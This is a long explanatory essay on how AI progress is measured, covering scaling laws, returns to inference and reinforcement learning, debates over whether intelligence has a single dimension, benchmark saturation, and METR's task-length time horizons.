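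Past population growth hints that such feedback can be strong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the human population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. He was commenting on Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, in which Felten wrote that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. Christiano agreed that growth can't accelerate forever, but thought it might speed up a good deal more first.

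### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues tested whether the chess result holds elsewhere. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The last column gives the share of the variation in performance that this line accounts for.

| Field | Measure of performance | Change with 10x computing | Variation explained |
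|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | −0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | +43 percentage points | 85% |

The chess figure agrees with the 200 points that IBM's Deep Blue team expected from a tenfold speed-up when planning the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. The protein figure rests on only five data points, because few developers report how much computing they use. The oil result comes from one company, after the researchers excluded three others whose data were too sparse or unreliable. It already allows for new wells getting harder to find.

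These figures suggest that if a fixed budget bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, a chess program would gain about 35 points and three-day forecasts would improve by about a twentieth of a degree each year. People usually wanted faster progress and spent more to get it. Thompson and colleagues found long periods in these fields when costs rose by orders of magnitude, and they expect progress to slow as Moore's law runs out.

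The last column probably overstates computing's contribution, because a line fitted to computing alone also includes some of the gains from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program, running on a personal computer from 1994, would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second to play at that level. Algorithms must therefore have contributed much more than the 12% that the chess regression leaves unexplained.

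The paper relies on engineers' own experiments as evidence that computing causes the gains. For instance, a weather service can let a forecast that normally takes one hour to compute run for two, and see whether it gets better. Such experiments are stronger evidence of cause than a correlation over time, though they don't show how much of the gains came from computing and how much from other factors.

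Thompson and colleagues also tried a power law, in which performance is proportional to computing raised to some exponent, and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. With an exponent that small, a power law is hard to tell from a logarithm. At an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies performance by 1.12, so three such increases take a score of 100 to 112, 126 and then 141. A logarithm that starts the same way goes to 112, 124 and 137. But if computing keeps growing exponentially, performance grows exponentially under the power law, though slowly, and only linearly under the logarithm, so the two eventually move far apart.

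### Scaling laws for language models

Developers of language models use power laws to plan their training runs. During its main training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A scaling law relates the loss to the resources used in training. In its simplest form, with *C* for training compute, it is

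L = k · C^(−α)

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020, with separate laws relating loss to computing, data and model size. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives their exponent for computing as 0.050. Ten times the computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%.

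| Increase in computing | Cut in loss | Time at 1.4x a year (cheaper hardware only) | Time at 5x a year (recent training compute) | Time at 15x a year (effective compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 11% | 7 years | 1.4 years | 10 months |
| 100x | 21% | 14 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000x | 29% | 21 years | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1,000,000x | 50% | 41 years | 8.6 years | 5.1 years |

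In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a different formula, which separates the number of parameters in the model, *N*, from the number of words or word fragments it trains on, *D*:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that remains however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. If a developer divides the computing (C) between model size and data in the best way, the sum of these two terms falls roughly as C^(−0.15), so ten times the computing removes about 30% of it.

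### The scaling paradox

Ord points out that if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, Kaplan's law implies that the computing required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Doubling accuracy therefore takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computing. Computer scientists would normally regard a problem that scales this badly as close to intractable, yet AI developers spent billions on larger models because of the same laws. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used roughly 70 times the computing of the model before and were visibly better, but Ord finds it unsurprising that 70 times the resources brought some improvement.

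He resolves the paradox by separating progress over time from progress per unit of resources. Progress over time has been impressive because developers had a lot of room to raise their spending and could hope for enormous returns, since a system that replaced much of human labour would repay the cost of almost any training run.

Two parts of Ord's case are weaker. He argues that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a constant factor and leave the poor scaling unchanged. The transformer is an exception. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Ord also thinks the newer fit implies even worse scaling, because its curve bends away from a power law. But a curve has to bend if it approaches a floor. Hoffmann's formula puts that floor at 1.69, so no amount of computing could halve a loss of 3 to 1.5. Total loss is therefore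 a poor measure of what a model can do.

### How small reductions in loss can matter

The loss is a logarithm, so a modest drop can mean a large improvement in prediction. If a model's loss falls by 11%, from 3 to 2.67, the probability it gives to the actual next word rises by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and the probability it gives to a whole passage of a hundred words rises by a factor of more than 100 trillion.

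Small improvements in reliability also add up over long tasks. Consider a task of 100 steps that fails if any one of them goes wrong:

| Chance of error at each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% nearly triples the success rate. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system can't correct them, which is too pessimistic for a system that checks its work.

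Improvements may also become valuable suddenly. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considers a task on which people have a constant error rate and an AI system's error rate falls exponentially. The system is no help until it overtakes people. If its error rate halves every year, it delivers half of its maximum possible benefit within a year of overtaking them, and three quarters within two. Felten still counts this against an intelligence explosion, because the benefit from improving at any one task levels off once errors are rare. His model leaves out price. A system that is slightly worse than people but costs a hundredth as much can be worth using well before it overtakes them.

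Ord accepts that real-world value may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a reader asked him whether the value of AI might be rising exponentially along with its cost. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, but leaves open whether such thresholds exist. Exponentially rising value or thresholds of this kind could make scaling worthwhile despite the small exponents. The scaling law doesn't settle whether either exists, because it predicts a model's loss but not which tasks the model will be able to do.

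### More computing for each answer

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their extra computing into inference. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can improve the results by allowing longer chains. OpenAI introduced its first such model, o1, with a chart on which accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose in a nearly straight line as computing increased.

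Ord warns in another essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), that many readers misunderstood this line. A straight line on a chart of Moore's law means exponential gains because the vertical axis is logarithmic. OpenAI's chart had a logarithmic horizontal axis instead, so its straight line meant that steady gains required exponentially more computing. A hundredfold increase in inference computing raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord found about the same slope for several other models and benchmarks, with ten times the computing adding about 30 percentage points.

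Repeated guessing produces a similar line. *Large Language Monkeys*, a paper Ord cites, ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Again the scores climbed from about 20% to 80% in nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. A straight line therefore can't show that a reasoning model does better than brute force, although Ord guesses that o1 does. A steeper slope or a higher plateau would be better evidence. He points to a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on which human experts gain far more from extra time on research tasks than the models do.

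Improving performance with more inference computing can be extremely expensive. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 32% for o1. But the best result used more than a thousand times as much inference computing as the cheapest version of o1. Ord put the cost at about $3,000 per puzzle, for work that an untrained person would do for $3. Ord (2025) noted in April that the benchmark's organisers had raised their cost estimate for the cheaper version of o3 tenfold, and he presumed that the cost of the expensive version had risen to $30,000 per puzzle.

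He expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, a rate at which a thousandfold gap would take five years to close. They fell much faster. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle. Extra inference computing can bring poor returns on any one model even while newer models make the same result much cheaper.

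### Returns to reinforcement learning

Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's charts suggest that this training scales even less well than inference. Ord infers from them that using 100 times more computing for reinforcement learning raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more. OpenAI's curve for o1 and o3 fits this fairly well, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

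Combining these figures with earlier estimates, Ord calculates that inference compute would have to grow roughly 1,000-fold, or reinforcement learning compute a million-fold, to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in pre-training compute (computing spent on learning to predict text). A 100-fold increase in pre-training compute separated one generation of GPT models from the next.

Reinforcement learning nevertheless brought gains for little extra computing at first, because developers started with so little of it. If it uses 1% as much computing as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total computing used in training by only 9%. Once the two are equal, as xAI's launch chart suggested they were for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that reinforcement learning had nearly run out of gains that take little extra computing.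 In the later discussion thread, he expected developers to return to a mixture of pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with parts of this but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. Ord estimated the slopes from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed the amounts of computing. Better training methods can also make the slope steeper. In one comparison, at much smaller scales than o1 or o3, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to economise early on, when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so its first models may be a poor guide to later ones.

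Academic researchers have since run controlled experiments. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that an S-shaped curve fits the results more reliably than a power law:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here *R* is the share of problems the model solves, *R0* is its starting share, *A* is the ceiling, *Cmid* is the amount of computing that produces half the possible gain, and *B* controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 80%, and *B* is 1. It solves 25% of problems at a tenth of *Cmid*, 50% at *Cmid* and 75% at ten times *Cmid*. Another tenfold increase adds less than five points. The middle of the curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so extending that line overestimates later gains.

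The ceiling depends on the model and the training method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that covers these experiments, reports that a larger model overtook a smaller one with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Pre-training a better model can therefore increase the performance gained from later computing.

More recent work gives reason for caution about long-range forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the S-shaped curve and a logarithmic line both fit the measured results almost perfectly. In mathematics, both give reliable predictions up to twice the compute used for the fit, which is about five months' growth in training compute. Coding and planning results vary more.

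### Whether smarter machines follow from faster ones

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses evidence of this kind to argue that fast growth in hardware doesn't imply fast growth in intelligence. Citing Thompson and colleagues, he claims that on almost any measure, exponential growth in computing has led "at best to linear growth in performance". He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes this happened to explain what it could mean.

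He is right that performance hasn't kept pace with hardware, as every measurement in this section shows. He also claims that if intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing, exponential growth in intelligence requires faster-than-exponential growth in computing. That is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing, but not if it follows a power law. If intelligence grew with the square root of computing, and computing doubled every two years, intelligence would double every four. With an exponent of 0.05, intelligence would take twenty times as long to double as computing, or about 41 years if computing grows 1.4x a year. Growth that slow would hardly be an explosion, so his conclusion may still be right, but it depends on the size of the exponent.

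Thorstad also disputes only one part of Kurzweil's forecast, the intelligence explosion. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. That wouldn't require an explosion. Chess programs surpassed every human player by improving at a steady 40 or 50 rating points a year.

Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that consistently grows exponentially and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR has since published a candidate, the time horizon, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete.

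## Why growth charts usually have no line for AI

METR's time horizon is a rare attempt to chart the growth of AI capability directly. Kurzweil's charts show AI only indirectly, through labels that mark where $1,000 of hardware matches some kind of brain. It is well documented that AI researchers had no agreed unit of ability, that people disagreed about whether ability has a single dimension, and that tests of AI soon became too easy. People who draw charts seldom explain what they left out, so we can only infer that these difficulties kept AI off the charts, but the inference is reasonable.

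### No unit of ability

In April 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly published an essay in the magazine Backchannel arguing that superhuman AI is a myth. He had asked a lot of AI experts for evidence that AI performance was growing exponentially, meaning that it doubled at regular intervals. They all told him that nobody had a metric for intelligence, and that progress didn't work that way anyway. Kelly doesn't name the experts or say how many he asked, so his essay is evidence that some researchers held this view, but not of how common it was.

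The two parts of the experts' answer are hard to reconcile. Without a metric, nobody can show that intelligence is growing exponentially or rule it out. Kelly nevertheless concluded that AI was "clearly not increasing exponentially" and that only the resources going into it were. The experts' answer supports the weaker conclusion that in 2017 there was no good evidence for exponential growth in intelligence.

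Kelly also asked Kurzweil, who replied that AI improves by levels and that each new level takes an exponential improvement in both computing and algorithms, so "we can expect to add levels linearly". He thought AI was not many levels short of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most reasoning and language, and that his date of 2029 still looked comfortable.

If Kurzweil is right, a chart of AI capability over time would be a straight line, however steeply the hardware curve rose. Kelly calls this almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, because explosive growth in effort produces only steady gains. Kurzweil still stands by his predicted date, because steady progress reaches a fixed target if effort grows fast enough.

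How fast effective compute must grow depends on how much of it each level of AI requires. Suppose each level takes 100 times as much as the one before. If effective compute grew only 1.4x a year, from cheaper hardware alone, a level would take about 14 years, and AI would not gain one between 2017 and 2029. At 15x a year, which includes higher spending and better algorithms, a level would take 1.7 years and AI would gain seven. Kurzweil didn't tell Kelly how many levels were missing or how much compute each would take. He also didn't explain how to tell which level a system has reached, so his levels can't serve as the unit on a chart.

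### Whether intelligence has a single dimension

Kelly's deeper objection is that intelligence has no unit. He asks readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Zoologists have found big differences in how animals think, but no evidence that animals can be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, far more than any person could, but people outdo squirrels at almost everything else.

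Kelly expects the same of machines. A calculator is already better than people at arithmetic, and a search engine has a better memory. He compares this with physical work, where machines as a group can beat any person at running or lifting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything they do. In his view, "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and an accurate chart would need a separate line for every ability.

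Felten replied in CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that people can compare abilities that have many dimensions. Playing center field in baseball, for example, takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and other skills. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so people can tell who is the better player without deciding how much each skill matters.

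Felten is right that "smarter" can have a meaning without a single dimension, but his example doesn't provide an axis for a chart. It ranks two players without measuring the distance between them, and it offers no ranking when each is better at some things. Felten expected machines and people each to remain better at some things for quite a while, with machines pulling ahead in more and more dimensions.

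A better reason to draw a single line comes from statistics. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers can measure the strength of this tendency by calculating how much of the variation between test-takers a single weighted sum of their scores can capture. On ten unrelated tests, the best weighted sum would capture only about a tenth of the variation. For people, it typically captures 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The share is usually higher when the test-takers are AI models and the tests are benchmarks.

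| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation captured by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?* | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different tests and methods, so the differences between rows mean little. Zhu, for example, counts each reasoning-length setting of a model as a separate model. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a lower share, about half, in a more varied set of benchmarks. Epoch AI also compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI cites this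 agreement as its reason for combining benchmarks into one index, the ECI.

Some of the agreement comes from the passage of time. In a school, taller children read better because they are older. Similarly, a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 on nearly every test, which makes all the tests correlate even if the abilities have nothing else in common. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general dimension. After Zhu removed this effect from the scores, the dimension's share of what the tests have in common fell from about 75% to 60%.

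This is less of a problem for a growth chart than it sounds, since the chart is meant to show improvement over time, but it does affect what the line means. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at everything, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are unrelated but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. But in the contingent world, a line on a chart would keep rising only as long as developers kept paying, and it would provide little evidence about abilities that nobody had paid to improve.

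Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, much weaker dimension in its data. Models at one end of this dimension do well at tasks that involve operating a computer and poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models furthest in that direction were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on computer tasks.

Krakauer's data suggest that the single dimension may be starting to describe models less well. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began to release models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning. But the second figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer calls such results provisional. Zhu's larger sample, from July 2026, still has one dominant dimension.

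A single index loses some information about a model, but apparently not much. Zhu also tested this by predicting models' scores on each of four benchmarks of professional work from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. Using three dimensions instead of one reduced the squared error by an amount equal to about 4% of the variation in scores, but with a different family of prediction methods, one dimension did better than three.

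These findings answer Kelly's objection for comparisons among current AI models. They don't justify putting people, squirrels and language models on one line, because a correlation among models gives no reason to expect the same pattern among other minds. They also came too late for Kurzweil's books of 1999 and 2005. Researchers could calculate such correlations only after many general-purpose models had taken the same tests, and in 2005 a chess program could not take a reading test.

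### The scale decides the shape

Even with a single dimension, whoever draws the chart must choose a scale, and the choice can turn linear progress into exponential progress. Suppose a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year, the rate in Felten's chart of computer chess, and keeps playing an opponent who never improves. Its odds are the number of points it wins for each point the opponent wins. They equal 10^(*d*/400), where *d* is its lead in rating points, so every year they multiply by

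10^(50/400) ≈ 1.33

Starting from equal strength, the program progresses like this:

| Years | Lead in Elo points | Odds | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 12 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating rises in a straight line, while the odds grow exponentially, doubling every 2.4 years, which is not much slower than Moore's law. The share of points won rises quickly and then flattens out, as if progress had nearly stopped. Plotting the odds on a logarithmic axis would reproduce Felten's straight line exactly, but the chart would look like one of Kurzweil's and could be captioned "exponential growth".

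Readers of Felten's chart raised this objection, and he answered it in a follow-up post for Princeton CITP on 8 January 2018. He invented ExpElo, an exponential version of the Elo rating. It uses the ratio of two ratings where Elo uses the difference, but the predictions are identical. Felten accepted that anything that improves has both a linear measure and an exponential one, because anyone can exponentiate a measure that grows linearly or take the logarithm of one that grows exponentially.

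Felten still preferred Elo as the natural measure for chess, noting that the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes that are each 200 points wide. This argument is reasonable for human players but weaker for programs rated hundreds of points above every human, for which the federation has no classes. A reader, Sami Liedes, commented that players can only be ordered from worse to better, and that any numbers attached to that order are arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the share of images that a recognition program gets wrong.

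Error rates have the same problem, though. If a program's error rate falls from 20% to 10% to 5%, it halves at each step, which is exponential improvement. Measured by accuracy, the same improvement goes from 80% to 90% to 95%, which looks like a slowdown. Another reader asked Felten whether someone who scores 75% on a mathematics test is 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 50%, and what that would mean.

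Calculations per dollar don't have this problem because calculations add up. Two identical computers perform twice as many calculations per second as one, and a computer that is switched off performs none, so "twice as much computing" means the same thing at every point on the curve. Abilities don't add up. Two chess programs rated 1,500 don't make a 3,000-rated player together, and a rating of zero doesn't mean a player can't play at all. The scale of the ECI is just as arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so the 15% higher score doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

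Counting calculations has its own drawback, because few people want calculations for their own sake. In his post on chess for Princeton CITP, Felten noted that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold without making anyone ten billion times happier. The hardware curve has a well-defined shape because anyone can count calculations, but it doesn't measure how much the results are worth.

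Progress on ordinary benchmarks doesn't follow a single shape either. Krakauer tracked the best score so far on each of five popular benchmarks and looked for the type of curve that best fitted its rise. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks followed straight lines. Scores on tests of general and scientific knowledge followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off just above 90%. The best fit for a coding test was a different S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 104%, which is more than any model can score. Each fit used ten points or fewer, so the differences may be partly noise, but someone could make AI's progress look steady or about to stop by choosing a particular benchmark.

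The date when AI passes people at a task doesn't depend on the scale used to measure ability. If a program overtakes the world champion in a certain year, it does so in that year on Elo, ExpElo and any other scale that keeps players in the same order. Without a natural unit, though, a claim that AI is improving exponentially is neither true nor false unless it specifies a scale.

### Tests wear out

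Tests of AI rarely stay useful long enough to produce a long record. SWE-bench Verified, for example, was for a while the standard test of whether AI could do a programmer's work. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code to fix each problem, and automatic tests check the result.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and gave it up eighteen months later, on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Hardware price-performance takes slightly longer than that to double, even at the faster recent rate, so a chart covering only the benchmark's life would show less than one doubling.

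Progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test was the cause, OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. If no correct solution could pass those tests, the highest score a model could fairly earn was about 84%, so a model at 80.9% had only about three points left to gain.

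OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that problems and their solutions had got into models' training data. A contaminated model may reproduce a solution from that data instead of working it out. Contamination therefore makes models look better than they are, while bad tests make them look worse. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

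Most benchmarks eventually become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined sixty benchmarks and, as Zhu reports, found that nearly half were saturated. The paper also found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation, more so than its designers' precautions. Benchmarks with known faults were saturated more often, but they were also older, at 51.5 months on average compared with 30.9, so the faults may not be the cause.

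When researchers replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, the new scores don't continue the old series. The same model might score 81% on the old test and 40% on the new one. Joining the two series requires running the same models on both tests, which often doesn't happen. Krakauer collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks and found that only 42% of the possible scores existed. Nobody had tested recent models on the early benchmarks, which had become too easy to be interesting, and the recent benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out. He calls this changing set of tests a "moving battery".

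Epoch AI built the ECI partly to bridge such gaps, by comparing models that share some benchmarks but not others. Chess didn't need such an index because players are rated by their results against each other. When programs became too strong for one opponent, they could play a stronger one, and the ratings continued. This is probably why the longest record of AI's ability comes from chess.

### What Kurzweil chose to plot

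Some critics suspect that the line is missing because Kurzweil plotted only what supported his case. A common complaint about *The Singularity Is Near* is that it collects technologies that improved exponentially and omits those that didn't. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed some of its charts, including those for brain-scan resolution, Internet hosts and the cost of reading DNA. "You name it, he'll plot it on a log scale," he wrote. Aaronson pointed to transport and energy, where progress seemed to have slowed. Concorde, the fastest airliner to see long service, first flew in 1969 and retired in 2003 without a successor.

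Examples like these are evidence against a general law of accelerating technology. They are much weaker evidence against the hardware curve, which is supported by its own data. They also don't show that Kurzweil left AI off his charts because the line would have looked bad.

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum found the forecast of intelligent machines convincing but objected to a chart of the time between major inventions. Ten thousand years ago the gap was several thousand years, and a century ago it was a few decades. The chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. When Drum extended its line to the month before he was writing, it implied that inventions as important as the telephone should by then be arriving about once a week.

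Kurzweil replied by email that a chart of this kind can't be extended into the future. Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal one shows how long ago something happened, so the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago takes up as much space as the period from ten years ago to one. The axis never reaches the present, let alone the future. He wrote that the chart could show that change had sped up in the past, but that a forecast needs an ordinary time axis.

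He is right about the future, but Drum had extended the line only through thirty years that had already passed. The reply doesn't explain why the chart left those years out or why the pattern failed in them. A better defence is that it takes decades to recognise which inventions were major, but that also weakens the chart. The gap between inventions on its line is always roughly the same fraction of the time that has passed since. A list would produce that line whenever its author remembered recent events in more detail than distant ones, whether or not change had sped up.

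None of this applies directly to the hardware curve, which has an ordinary time axis and whose points Kurzweil has kept up to date. But the exchange shows why readers should ask where a chart begins and ends and who chose the points on it.

The best defence of Kurzweil's choice is that he plotted what people could measure. The charts that Aaronson lists show costs, physical sizes or numbers of things, all of which can double in a clear sense. The experts told Kelly that intelligence isn't that kind of quantity. Kurzweil doesn't give this reason in his replies to Kelly or Drum, so it remains a guess, but it explains what is on his charts at least as well as cherry-picking does.

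This defence is incomplete, because by 2005 there were records for individual tasks. Computer chess ratings had been rising in a straight line since the 1980s, and speech recognition accuracy had, by Fortner's account, stopped improving in 2001. Neither record measured AI as a whole, but readers who saw them next to the hardware curve could have learned that computing can grow exponentially while performance on a task improves linearly, or not at all for years.

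A simpler explanation may be that nobody knew how to extend a line for AI into the future. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued that Moore's law is useless for predicting when AI will arrive, because that depends on research breakthroughs, which are very hard to time. He also criticized Aaronson's guess that human-level AI would take many more centuries or even millennia, because he thought Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build it for knowledge that it was far away.

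### Brain labels in place of a line

Kurzweil's hardware charts have no line for AI, so they rely on brain labels to connect computing power to intelligence. The vertical axis measures calculations per second, but readers can easily mistake it for a scale of intelligence on which computers pass one animal after another. Kelly objects to this idea of intelligence as a ladder. The labels assume that minds can be ranked in a single order by computing power, and unlike a benchmark index, they aren't based on tests of what machines can do.

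Drum's post shows how easily readers go from growth in computing power to a forecast about AI. He summarised Kurzweil as believing that computing power was the only obstacle to real AI, although Kurzweil had written that hardware was not sufficient. Drum also wrote that a $1,000 computer had the power of an insect's brain and needed to become about a billion times more powerful to match a human's. By Kurzweil's formula and his 2001 estimate for the human brain, the gap in 2005 was only about 400,000-fold. A sympathetic reader could thus expect intelligent machines in about twenty years while being wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 about the quantity on the chart's axis.

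## What AI progress looks like on its own scales

Two research organisations now plot AI capability over time, which Kurzweil's charts do not show. METR plots the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and its line rises exponentially. Epoch AI combines benchmark scores into an index, the ECI, and its line is nearly straight. Both lines became steeper around 2024. The two charts cover many of the same models, so the difference in shape must come from how each organisation builds its scale.

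### How METR times a task

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 software and AI research tasks. A person needs 1 to 30 seconds for 66 of them and between one minute and 30 hours for another 97. The other seven are research problems for which METR allows eight hours each.

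| Typical human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast |

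METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the longer tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for working faster than others. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks in a web app that allowed precise timing. Altogether, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts.

Kwa and colleagues measure a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. They found that the geometric mean predicts AI performance better than the ordinary average. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

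Leaving out people's failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and on the longer tasks more than half of the attempts often failed. This bias makes AI systems look worse. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to people, they got a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although they had paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early.

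A second bias makes the AI systems look better. The hired professionals had never seen the code, and people who know a project work much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on a few real problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. One fix took an employee five minutes and a contractor 81. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

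### Reading off the 50% point

Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

P(success) = σ( β · (ln h − ln t) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and the fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is σ(0), or 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The value of *β* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

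In the original data, the horizon at 80% success was between a quarter and a sixth as long as the horizon at 50%. If it is a fifth as long, *β* is ln 4 / ln 5, or 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes has the following curve:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 20 minutes | 80% |
| 100 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 20 minutes | 20% |
| 42 hours | 6% |

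A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length is usually more reliable on some of those tasks than on others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new results, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty for an AI system.

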